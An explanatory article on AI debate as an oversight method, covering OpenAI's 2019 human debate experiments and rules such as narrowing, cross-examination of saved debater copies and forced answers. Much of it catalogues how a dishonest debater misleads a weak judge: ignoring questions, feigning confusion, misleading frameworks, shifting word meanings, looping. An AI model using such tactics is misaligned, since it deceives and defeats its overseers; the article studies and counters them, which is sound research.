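# Cross-examination, forced answers and narrowing rules in AI debate

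## How an AI debate works and how a debater can avoid the point

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, which the training process rewards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

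Having people rate a system's answers is simpler than debate, but it runs into trouble once the raters can no longer recognise a good answer. In *Writeup*, their account of OpenAI's debate research in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. Debate is like hiring a second physicist who is paid for showing what is wrong with the first one's answer.

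This works only if the first physicist has to deal with what the second one says, and a debater with a weak case has reason to avoid doing so. It can change the subject, ask for clarification it does not need, or change what its earlier words meant without saying so. Such moves, called evasions, avoid a question or objection without conceding it. The original game does little to stop them.

### The game of 2018

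Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge looks at the question, answers and statements and decides who won. The instruction to the judge can be as brief as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning. Only one can win, so the reward is zero-sum, and anything that raises one debater's chance lowers the other's by the same amount. Irving and colleagues considered a scheme that would reward both debaters when both were honest. But nobody has a definition of honesty that the training process could use, so the two systems could settle on the same consistent lie and both be rewarded. Under the zero-sum reward, a debater gains by exposing its opponent's lies.

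Debates matter mainly during training. Afterwards, a user can take the system's opening answer without a debate, since a system that has learned to win debates should open with an answer it can defend. A person also doesn't have to judge every training debate, because a second model can learn to predict human verdicts and supply most of the rewards.

The paper's running example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and now the judge leans towards Alice. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bob wins. The debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty does not end it, because the judge felt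 fairly certain that Bob was right after the second statement and that Alice was right after the third.

Alice might instead have responded to Bali by dropping Alaska and proposing Hawaii. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, she would then lose at once, since Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. A debater also loses if one of their points is refuted, even if they made several others. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, speakers are penalized for leaving any opposing argument unanswered. This difference keeps AI debates short, because the judge sees only one path through the enormous tree of points, replies and replies to replies that would fully justify Bali.

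### Why honesty was supposed to win

The proposal rests on its inventors' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they treat as a question for experiment. The intuition is that a lie has to fit with everything around it, so each challenge forces a further lie, until the liar asserts something that even a weak judge can see is false.

Irving and colleagues built a small website to try debate with people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal one pixel. In their example, Alice truthfully points to a spot as the cat's green eye. Bob, who must argue for a dog, calls it a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green above or below the spot. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice then reveals. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult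 once the players knew it well.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes the hope that a misleading debater will fail to counter an honest one because the honest points look more consistent to the judge. For this to work, the debaters must be reasonably well matched and the judge must be good enough at following arguments. If the judge's ability is below some threshold, the debate might amplify the judge's biases.

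The third condition, which evasion breaks, is that each debater must pick its best objection and the other must answer it. Otherwise, a single path is not evidence about the whole tree. Beth Barnes made the first half of this point in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. She said that a win in one transcript is evidence for the winning answer only assuming the opponent raised all the relevant criticisms. The replies matter too. If Bob had responded to the passport problem by praising the beaches, the judge would have learned nothing from the debate about whether the trip was possible, but a judge who likes beaches might still have voted for him.

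The 2018 paper includes one measurement of how much a liar gains by not committing to a specific claim. Two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they revealed. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could leave the digit open and win with any wrong verdict. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. No one can dodge a question in a game without language, so this only loosely resembles evasion in a debate. In both, though, an honest player who knows which lie to refute can spend every move refuting it.

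### OpenAI's debates between people in 2019

Because language models of the time could not hold a debate worth judging, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed that people play all the parts. A team at OpenAI did this in the second half of 2019. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other used whatever means worked to defend a clearly worse one.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thought and little mathematics. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader must work out whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, the ice melts into that same weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing. The team wanted questions that debaters could answer reliably, that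 smart, attentive judges often got wrong, and that had no decisive argument for the right answer. A question about the odd behaviour of slinkies did not meet these criteria, because videos settled what happens and nobody on the team could explain why.

At first the debaters took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines: their accuracy before reading anything, and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer. But the workers tended to rush, and the team then turned to more capable judges who could talk with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on one.

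Barnes and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these free-text debates, and Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team did. Their diagnosis rests on the judgment of people who ran the debates and often took part in them. Still, the sessions lasted an hour, which makes it hard to blame the failures entirely on careless judges.

After this, the team stopped looking for small statistical gains over a baseline and set a much higher standard. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read and decide, and everyone involved should feel that dishonest answers are at a fundamental disadvantage. The team came to believe that free-text debate would not meet this standard and began to change the rules.

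### The evasions

The simplest way to evade the point was to ignore a question. Suppose the honest debater asks how much water the ice displaces while it floats, and the dishonest debater next talks about how high the bubble makes the ice float. Barnes and colleagues saw debaters also ignore requests to focus on one part of the argument.

Other debaters replied without answering. In one exchange about an iceberg, the honest debater secured agreement on a simple case, then asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater replied, "What do you mean by the density varying?" and asked whether the overall density stayed constant. According to the team, the dishonest debater was pretending not to understand in order to play for time. The same reply ended by asking why the honest debater gave the same answer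 for two cases with different densities, which was an attempt to take over the direction of the debate.

A debater could also protest that a question was too poorly specified to answer. Barnes and colleagues imagine one who, when asked to agree that something is true, replies that "the claim is framed in the wrong way." Because this objection is sometimes valid, it is a good way to hide an evasion.

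Often the two sides repeated slightly different versions of their most compelling point. Suppose the dishonest debater's best point is that the bubble takes up room under the water and then disappears. When asked about weight, the debater compares the bubble to a balloon in a bath, and when asked again, to a cork. Irving and colleagues had worried that a judge might see one of a debater's points refuted and still believe a more convincing one. Repetition keeps the judge's attention on the more convincing point. Barnes told Filan that a debater can also deflect a criticism by claiming that the real problem lies in the opponent's argument, or by pretending that the opponent was talking about something else.

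The misleading framework is subtler, because every statement in it can be true. The dishonest debater breaks the problem down in the wrong way and then fills in the parts correctly. On the ice-cube puzzle, the debater might argue that water level depends on how much room things take up, that ice takes up more room than the water it melts into, and that the bubble also takes up room and its air escapes, so the level must fall. The second and third claims are correct, and the first sounds like common sense, but the framework leaves out the part of the ice above the waterline. An honest debater who attacks the individual claims finds little to refute. The team noticed that debates went worse when the dishonest side built the case and the honest side could only attack it than when the roles were reversed.

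Finally, a debater could shift the meaning of a word. In one of the iceberg debates, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice together with the air inside it, in which case its displacement does not increase. It can also mean the ice alone, which takes up more space below the waterline once the air has gone, but this gives no reason for the water to spill. The debater meant the whole object when the opponent disputed the spilling, and the ice alone when the opponent disputed the increase. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this took many characters, required a patient judge and did not work reliably. Barnes and colleagues expected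 the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than displacement.

### Why the judges lost track

Part of the trouble was that judges found it hard to remember which objections and questions had been answered. In the exchange about density, a single reply from the dishonest debater raised the number of open questions from one to at least three: the original, the request for clarification and the new question about the two cases. An honest debater who responds to the last two will probably use up the 350-character statement, and by then the original question is two statements back. An honest debater who refuses to respond to them looks evasive.

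A judge with perfect notes would still have struggled. The request for clarification was sensible for a berg of uneven density. The water level stays the same at any density as long as the ice floats, but a judge has to know the physics to see that, and the debate is held because the judge lacks that knowledge. Barnes made the same argument to Filan about a judge who reads very closely. Two physicists discuss a problem that the judge does not understand at all, and each claims the other's argument has a flaw. The judge cannot tell which alleged flaw deserves attention. The debaters can, but nothing in a free-text debate forces the dishonest one to act on that knowledge.

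Barnes and colleagues point out that a judge cannot prevent dodging simply by ruling against whoever makes an ambiguous argument, because honest debaters inevitably say ambiguous things too.

The zero-sum reward gives a dishonest debater a reason to confuse the judge. A debater whose error is obvious should lose nearly every time, but it wins about half the time if it can muddle the exchange until the judge has to guess. Training on those verdicts would reinforce the muddling.

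### Three kinds of rule

Designers have responded with rules of three kinds, each suited to different evasions.

Narrowing makes one disputed subclaim the whole topic of the next round, and the verdict depends on the last round. Designers use it against debaters who ignore a question, repeat their best point or answer one accusation with another, because all of these tactics depend on being able to leave the disputed subclaim. In *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up, Barnes and Christiano list such structured rounds as their solution to evasiveness. To deal with misleading frameworks, they add an item to each round about which answer the round's claims support. The honest debater can then choose to argue about that item when every separate claim is true.

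Cross-examination lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent that has not seen the later parts of the debate. It is meant to catch a debater who changes what a word means partway through. The OpenAI team felt the need for it most after it had begun narrowing, because a short claim taken out of context is easier to reinterpret.

Under a forced-answer rule, a debater must choose a reply from a permitted set and is penalized for giving none. The rule is useful against debaters who avoid a question by claiming not to understand it, calling it ill-specified or asking another question in return. The team's revised rules of 2019 already contained a simple version, in which a debater facing an objection had to either concede it or challenge it and stake the whole debate on the outcome.

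## Narrowing the debate to one disputed claim

By the end of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had worked out a full set of rules for narrowing, which they called recursion.

### How a round works

1. Both debaters state their position and support it with two to four subclaims. They write at the same time, and each has 250 characters for the position and subclaims together.
2. Each debater reads the other's argument and objects to it, again at the same time and within 250 characters. An objection can attack one subclaim or the way the subclaims fit together.
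3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection it has received. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it was aimed at.
4. One challenged objection, together with the claim it attacks, becomes the topic of the next round. One debater defends the claim and the other defends the objection.
5. The debaters carry on until they reach a limit on the number of rounds or have no challenged objections left. The judge then decides the final round, and with it the whole debate, by asking whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it.

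Barnes and colleagues illustrate the format with a dispute about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says there are eight. To account for the extra prime, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater says there are four, and this disagreement becomes the next topic. The dishonest debater then claims that there are two primes between 5 and 10, and the honest debater says there is only one. A judge can check this by trying four or five numbers. If the judge finds only 7, the honest debater wins the debate about the primes up to 20 without the judge having to count them all.

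Both sides have to build their own case because the team had seen honest debaters struggle when they could only attack the other side's case. The two sides write at the same time, which removes any advantage from going first or last.

The judge receives all the rounds in one document but should concentrate on the last round and use the earlier ones to understand what its words refer to.

A debate can also stop early because nobody has challenged an objection. The team told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted each conceded objection as valid, and that no other claim was open to an obvious objection. The team was fairly sure that this instruction was wrong, because debaters also concede for tactical reasons. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, and the opponent raises a minor, mistaken objection that the debater would defeat 85% of the time. If conceding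 leaves the debater with an 88% chance of winning, conceding is the better move, but the judge will then treat the mistaken objection as valid.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

The judge also makes the stronger assumption that at least one of the two debaters is perfectly honest and never misleads. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can therefore take it as true without checking it. In the primes example, both debaters agree that there are four primes between 11 and 20, so the judge can ignore that half of the problem. If the judge finds compelling evidence that one debater has lied or misled, that debater loses, so the judge doesn't have to weigh the overall strength of two arguments about an unfamiliar subject, which can be much harder than spotting a lie.

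Nothing guarantees that either debater is honest, but Barnes and colleagues defend having the judge assume that one of them is, because of the incentives this creates. If a judge who makes this assumption prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play as well as possible will be honest. This holds even if the judge makes mistakes in debates between two liars.

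A system at the start of training is far from the best strategy and has to improve in small steps. The team worried that its judges would reward complete honesty over dishonesty but wouldn't reliably reward a debater for being somewhat less dishonest, which would leave the system no way to improve gradually. A reader commenting on Barnes and colleagues' account suggested that gradual improvement might still be possible if judges rule against the first debater caught in a lie, since the one that lies more blatantly should usually be caught sooner. But the reader expected this to depend on how judges treat lies about side issues, because a cornered debater will start arguing that the point is irrelevant.

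### Finding one false step among 1,024

The judge could do the whole primes problem by hand, so narrowing is less impressive there than on a problem too large for the judge to do alone.

Take a computation that starts with the number 1. At each step, the computer doubles the number and keeps only the last two digits, and it does this 1,024 times. The correct result is 16. The dishonest debater claims that it is 32, having made one mistake at step 601 and calculated correctly from there on. The judge can double a two-digit number but has no time to do it 1,024 times. (This particular computation has a mathematical shortcut, which the judge doesn't know.)

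The honest debater objects to the 32, so the dishonest debater has to support it by stating the number at step 512, the halfway point. The dishonest debater answers 96, which is correct. But 96 does not lead to 32 in the remaining 512 steps, so the honest debater disputes the second half. The dishonest debater must then state the number at step 768, the middle of that half, and answers 12. The last 256 steps do lead from 12 to 32, so the error must lie between steps 512 and 768, and the honest debater disputes that stretch. They continue in this way for ten rounds.

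| Round | Steps in dispute | Midpoint | Dishonest debater's number | Correct number | Half that the honest debater disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,024 | 512 | 96 | 96 | later |
| 2 | 512 to 1,024 | 768 | 12 | 56 | earlier |
| 3 | 512 to 768 | 640 | 52 | 76 | earlier |
| 4 | 512 to 640 | 576 | 36 | 36 | later |
| 5 | 576 to 640 | 608 | 12 | 56 | earlier |
| 6 | 576 to 608 | 592 | 96 | 96 | later |
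| 7 | 592 to 608 | 600 | 76 | 76 | later |
| 8 | 600 to 608 | 604 | 32 | 16 | earlier |
| 9 | 600 to 604 | 602 | 08 | 04 | earlier |
| 10 | 600 to 602 | 601 | 54 | 52 | earlier |

After the tenth halving, only one step remains in dispute. The dishonest debater has claimed that the number is 76 after step 600 and 54 after step 601. The judge doubles 76, gets 152, keeps the last two digits, 52, and rules for the honest debater.

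The dishonest debater could not have escaped detection by telling a different lie. If the starting number is right and the final number is wrong, at least one half of the computation must contain an error, whatever number the debater gives for the middle. That half can be split in the same way, and so on until the error is narrowed to a single step.

### Why a short debate can settle an enormous question

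Each time the computation doubles in length, the debate needs only one more round. Ten halvings were enough for 1,024 steps, twenty are enough for about a million, and a hundred are enough for a computation too long for any computer to finish.

Irving and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to connect debate with PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory. The memory may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, but the computation can take an astronomical amount of time. Examples include working out perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of moves and counting the primes below an enormous number.

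In the halving example, the memory limit lets the debaters write down the state of the computation at each midpoint, which takes only two digits. If the computation had to remember more than the judge could read, the debaters could not tell the judge exactly what they were disagreeing about.

The general proof treats the judge as a computer program whose running time is again limited by a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can settle only questions it can work out directly. If one AI system proposes an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a second system may then look for a flaw, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a proposal that survives every possible reply?" Each further turn adds another layer, so a third turn lets the judge settle whether some proposal can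 be defended against every reply with a counter-reply. If the number of turns can grow with the question's length, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a judge with this time limit for which perfect play produces the right answer.

The theorem depends heavily on perfect play and puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. In the example, the honest debater had to know that the number at step 768 should have been 56. An honest debater who could only guess which half was false would reach the bad step in about one debate out of 1,024. The UK AI Security Institute describes this kind of debate as promising but vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

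The result also assumes that the judge reliably gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The last disagreement might be whether three statements that both debaters accept imply that a certain "free functor" is unique. A person can sometimes check the logic without knowing what a functor is, but Irving and colleagues leave open whether people do this well, or whether a debater could fool them with a step that only looks logical.

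More recent theoretical work studies how little the judge has to read. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts each appeal to human judgment as a query and looks for debate rules that need few of them. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits of a debate that the judge must inspect. They prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs grows only logarithmically with the question's length. They also show that if a circuit with *s* components can compute the answer, the judge needs at most log *s* + 3 bits, which is about 23 for a circuit with a million components.

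This is encouraging for keeping judge effort low, but the judge in these proofs reads bits, each a single 0 or 1, and never misunderstands them. Human judges read sentences, which can take far more effort to interpret than to read.

### What the judge takes on trust

The judge in the halving example never checked that the number at step 512 was 96. Why should the judge believe any of the intermediate numbers?

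In *How should AI debate be judged?*, the Alignment Forum user abramdemski (2020) pursued this question with a simpler task. A judge who can add only two numbers at a time must decide the total of a long list. One debater says the total is 92 and offers no breakdown. The other says it is 91, with 50 in the first half and 41 in the second. The breakdown gives the opponent two more statements to attack, so it is unclear why a debater would offer one. Even if both debaters did, the transcript would consist mostly of sums the judge hadn't checked. A judge who believed only what they could verify would still not know the total.

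The 2019 rules deal with the refusal to give a breakdown, since each debater has to supply subclaims. The problem of trust is harder. Paul Christiano, who helped write those rules, replied to abramdemski that the judge should make a best guess if the debate has no time left. If time remains and nobody has challenged a statement, he said, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in that time.

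On this view, the judge accepts the 96 because a skilled opponent trying to win would have challenged it successfully if it were false. Christiano acknowledged that the judge could not rely on this early in training, when neither debater can spot a false sum or prove that it is false. Even late in training, silence would show only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge.

### Questions that do not divide cleanly

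Halving works because each step of the computation has one correct result. Irving and colleagues point out that it breaks down when the steps involve chance. Suppose the 1,024 steps are tosses of a fair coin, and the question is what a typical series looks like. A dishonest debater presents a series of 1,024 heads. The honest debater can ask about any stretch and narrow the debate to any single toss, but heads is a normal result for one toss. The series is extremely unlikely as a whole, but the debate no longer considers the whole series once it has narrowed to one toss.

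With coins, the honest debater can point to the total number of heads. Irving and colleagues doubt that such a measure always exists. The honest debater could instead present a second plausible series that leads to a different conclusion, but a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a reasonable series. Fixing all the random outcomes in advance as part of the question would preserve the theorem, but the debaters would then have to predict the consequences of those exact outcomes, which real systems probably could not learn to do. Irving and colleagues leave the problem open.

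Evidence that builds up from many sources raises a similar difficulty. If ten weak clues together make a strong case, an opponent can pick the weakest and show that it proves little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the debater who presented it has overstated it. They also suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the pieces of evidence combine by simple addition, but Irving and colleagues are less sure about more complicated combinations.

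Stated probabilities create their own scoring problem, which Barnes and Christiano describe in their 2020 update. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge just picks the better answer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore replace the win-or-lose reward with a score that penalizes misplaced confidence. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points over its opponent when the claim is true but loses about 5.3 when it is false, so it scores lower than its opponent on average.

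### Who chooses the next topic

A round can produce several challenged objections, but only one can become the next topic. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose it. They had no settled view on how to choose and wanted a hard test. If the honest debater won even when its opponent chose the topic, it should also win under a more favorable rule.

In theory, an honest debater should not be hurt when a dishonest opponent steers the debate towards one of its own objections, because the honest debater can keep defending a true claim down to a step the judge can check. In practice, some true claims are much harder to explain than others. The honest debater might find a glaring error in the case about the ice cube but never get a round to expose it, because the opponent prefers to argue about the buoyancy of air.

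The rule also depends on knowing which debater is dishonest. The experimenters knew this because they had assigned the roles. When two AI systems debate a question whose answer nobody knows, nobody can make sure the dishonest one gets the choice.

Barnes and Christiano suggest that each debater propose a topic and that one of the two be chosen at random, which avoids this problem. But the dishonest debater can then use a trick they call looping. Whenever it wins the draw, it can ask the same question again and make that the topic, so the debate may never reach a claim the judge understands.

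Suppose the honest debater needs ten halvings to expose the false step among 1,024, and the dishonest debater returns to the original question every time it wins the draw. The honest debater then needs to win ten draws in a row, which takes 2,046 rounds on average, so the judge would do better to check all 1,024 steps.

A limit on the number of rounds guarantees that the debate ends, but debaters may still have a reason to loop. A dishonest debater can use up the rounds and leave the judge with a final round that is still too broad to check.

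Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to deduct points for narrowing the debate. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If only one is willing, that debater loses the points and chooses. If both are willing, one of them is picked at random. If neither is willing, the debate ends and the judge decides the current round.

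An honest debater who knows where the error is should be willing to lose points by returning to an old question, since each return brings the judge closer to seeing the error. A dishonest debater who does the same loses points and gets no closer to winning, unless delay alone might confuse the judge.

A tiny penalty per round does little to discourage looping, but a large one may lead an honest debater to leave a false claim alone because exposing it would lose more points than it gains. At 1% of the score per round, ten halvings would take a tenth of the honest debater's score, and a longer argument would take more. The penalty also favours a debater who can reach the error in few steps, which helps the judge but disadvantages an honest debater whose case is long for good reasons.

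### When every subclaim is true

Narrowing the debate to a subclaim doesn't help if all the subclaims are true, as with the dishonest debater's two statements about how much space the ice and its bubble take up. If the honest debater has to dispute one of them, they will spend the next round arguing against a true claim.

The 2019 rules allowed objections to the structure of an argument as well as to its parts. Barnes and Christiano later built this into every round by adding the question "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The honest debater can accept both statements about the ice and make this question the next topic, so that the new round is about whether the two statements are enough to determine the water level. The debater can then argue that they aren't, because part of the ice floats above the surface and displaces no water.

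A bad answer must have either a bad subclaim or subclaims that fail to support it. The added question closes a gap in the logic by giving the honest debater something to dispute in both cases.

Narrowing the debate also lets a debater who thinks a subclaim is irrelevant make its relevance the next topic. Once the subclaim itself is the topic, calling it irrelevant does not count as a defence.

The added question takes the judge more effort than an ordinary subclaim, because it concerns how several statements fit together. In the halving example, the judge only has to see that two stretches of 512 steps make 1,024. In the ice-cube debate, the judge needs some idea of what determines the water level, which is close to the original question. The debaters can narrow this disagreement too, but it starts out broader than a disagreement over an ordinary subclaim.

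Barnes and Christiano also changed what the debaters argue about. Asking whether a claim is true can cause confusion, as with "the King of France is bald" when France has no king. In the later rules, each debater offers questions with answers, the opponent can propose different answers, and the two debate which answer is better.

### What narrowing stops, and what it makes worse

In the free-text debates, an honest debater could ask how much water the ice displaces and never get a reply. Under the narrowing rules, the honest debater instead raises the objection that the floating ice displaces only its own weight of water. The dishonest debater can concede this, which makes it part of their own argument, or challenge it, which can make it the whole topic of the next round. Comparing the bubble to a balloon or a cork no longer helps the dishonest debater, because the verdict now depends on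 the weight of the water.

The same rule deals with counter-accusations. A debater can still answer an objection by attacking something else, but that attack is a separate objection, and only one of the two can be the next topic. The judge no longer has to remember which questions are still open. Narrowing also stops a debater from retreating through a series of claims, provided that the debater has committed to where the error is. In Irving and colleagues' example of the long proof, Alice says that a particular lemma is the *first* mistake. If Bob shows that the lemma follows from earlier results, Alice cannot then reject those results, because she has already accepted everything before the lemma.

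Narrowing does less to prevent evasion within a round, since a debater can still pretend not to understand the final topic. It also makes one problem worse, because each round separates a claim from the argument that gave it its meaning.

In the last round of the primes debate, the dishonest debater claims that there are two primes between 5 and 10. This is true if "between" includes 5, because 5 and 7 are both prime. The full argument rules out that reading, because the debater has already counted 5 among the three primes up to 5 and would be counting it twice. But a judge who looks only at the last round sees a short claim that is true on a sensible reading.

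The judge can go back to the earlier rounds, which is easy with the primes but much harder in a physics debate. Barnes and colleagues found that in one such debate, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean either the volume of ice under the water or the larger displacement caused by the iceberg's weight. "Weight" also had two reasonable meanings, because the air holds the iceberg up very slightly. With 250 characters for a whole argument, neither debater has room to explain these distinctions, so the outcome may depend a few rounds later on a phrase that nobody has defined.

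The halving example would fail in the same way if its numbers were too long to write out. The dishonest debater would then describe the midpoint ambiguously, so that one reading fit the first half of the computation and another fit the second, but no single reading fit both. Once the honest debater disputed one half, the dishonest debater could choose the reading that made that half correct. To prevent this, the honest debater has to find out what the description means before the dishonest debater knows which half is disputed.

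## Cross-examining saved copies of a debater

A vague phrase helps a dishonest debater who can wait to see which part of the argument is under attack before explaining what the phrase meant. Barnes and colleagues describe the trick in general terms. The debater wants to establish a conclusion, Y, and offers two steps:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.

Suppose a debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two reasonable readings. On one reading X is true but does not imply Y, and on the other it implies Y but is false. Whichever step the opponent disputes, the debater adopts the reading that makes that step correct. A judge who concentrates on that step doesn't see that the other step fails on the same reading.

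The honest debater could ask what X means before choosing a step to dispute. This works if X has only two readings and the debaters have enough space to separate them. In the physics debates, a phrase could have more readings than the debaters had space to rule out, and the words they used to clarify it were also unclear. As long as two readings remain, the dishonest debater can keep switching between them.

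Barnes told Filan that she first considered making debaters write down every claim they might want to use and then argue only by referring to the list. She gave this up because there are far too many possible arguments to write out, and an opponent can always look for a question the list doesn't cover. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had once worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. She suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

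### How the questioning works

Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system running the debate saves a copy of that debater, which the opponent can question at any later point. The copy retains everything up to and including the statement but has no information about which claim became the next topic, so it can't tell which reading of the statement would be convenient. Under this rule, as Barnes explained to Filan, a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant if asked right after writing it.

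The 2019 rules set out the details:

- The questioner picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question of up to 200 characters.
- A copy of the debater who wrote that text answers in up to 200 characters.
- The questioner can ask the same question about ten times. The copies cannot communicate with each other.
- The questioner chooses which answer to show the judge. The question and answer then take the place of an argument that the questioner would otherwise have made.

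The questioning happens outside the judge's view, so the judge spends no time on unused answers. A quoted exchange can be longer than the argument it replaces (400 characters versus 250), but it should be easier to judge because the judge only has to notice that a debater's words conflict with its earlier explanation of them.

Questioners can also follow up on a vague answer, because the rules let them question the copy that gave it.

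### Two primes between 5 and 10

In the primes debate, the dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10: three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The honest debater asks a saved copy of its opponent to restate "between 5 and 10" using less-than, greater-than and equals signs. In Barnes and colleagues' example, the copy answers that it means greater than 5 and no greater than 10.

With that answer, the two ranges cover the numbers up to 10 without overlapping, but the second contains only one prime, 7. The honest debater disputes the claim that the second range contains two primes and quotes the answer next to that claim, so the judge doesn't have to search the earlier rounds to find out whether that range includes 5.

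If the copy had included 5, the debater would have counted it twice. The honest debater would then have accepted both counts and disputed the step from the counts to the total of five.

The dishonest debater loses in either case because the honest debater picks its target after hearing the answer. The dishonest debater's only other option is to answer inconsistently, with some copies including 5 and others leaving it out. The honest debater can then show the judge two different answers to the same question.

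### How many copies it takes to find a contradiction

Suppose a debater tries to avoid committing to one of two meanings, and its copies choose the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. The chance that five copies all choose the first is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%, and the chance that they all choose the second is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. In the other 91% of cases, at least two copies disagree.

| How the copies split between two meanings | Chance that five copies disagree | Chance that ten copies disagree |
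|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 94% | 99.8% |
| 60/40 | 91% | 99.4% |
| 80/20 | 67% | 89% |
| 90/10 | 41% | 65% |
| 99/1 | 5% | 10% |

If copies give one meaning 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, those questioned will usually all agree, but this barely helps the dishonest debater. It has in effect committed to the common meaning, and the honest debater can dispute whichever step is false under that meaning. If the dishonest debater switches to the rare meaning in the main debate, the honest debater can expose the switch by quoting one copy, since almost any copy will contradict it.

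The same arithmetic can hurt a truthful debater. If its copies misread a question 10% of the time, an opponent who asks ten copies has a 65% chance of getting at least one bad answer to quote. The judge sees the answer the opponent selected, and the 2019 rules don't require the opponent to mention the good ones. Questions designed to make truthful copies disagree would raise the error rate further.

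### The iceberg, and the debater who refuses to answer

In the primes example, there is a clear definition to ask for. Barnes and colleagues also work through the iceberg argument. The dishonest debater claims that when the air in the iceberg escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The honest debater asks a saved copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice.

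If the copies usually say that they meant only the ice, the honest debater can dispute the conclusion instead of the claim about displacement. Water spills over only if the total displacement increases, and the ice can take up more room below the waterline without increasing the total.

If the copies usually say they meant the ice and the air, the honest debater disputes the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air has escaped and doesn't sink with the ice. Barnes and colleagues think the honest debater should reliably win in both cases.

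They are less sure about a copy that refuses to answer or says that neither description is right. They hope that the honest debater can rephrase the question to meet the copy's complaint and, if the copy still won't answer, quote the exchange as evidence of evasion. But the complaint may be fair, for example because the phrase could also refer to the air that the iceberg displaces. As in the free-text debates, a judge who doesn't know the physics has to decide whether a refusal is reasonable, but now has a short exchange to examine instead of several tangled statements.

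Refusing to answer does put the debater at a disadvantage. Suppose the honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater whether it agrees that floating ice displaces its own weight of water, and the copy replies that the claim is badly framed. If the dishonest debater later relies on that claim, the honest debater can quote the reply. Barnes and colleagues argue that a debater must eventually make specific claims to support its case, and that it should have to commit to them early. They concede that this argument is "hand-wavy" and that some dishonest strategy may defeat the rule, probably by combining evasion with inconsistency.

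Questions like the one about floating ice are also useful when neither debater is being evasive. Since the judge accepts whatever both debaters agree on, neither has to use characters arguing for a claim that both accepted under questioning. This gives Barnes much of what she wanted from the list of claims, but each debater only has to commit to claims the opponent asks about.

### Saving a copy of a language model

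Saving a language model partway through a debate requires little more than keeping the transcript. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes two ways to get independent copies. One is to run several copies of the same model. A more efficient way is to query the model again after removing the debate's earlier messages from its context, the text it can see.

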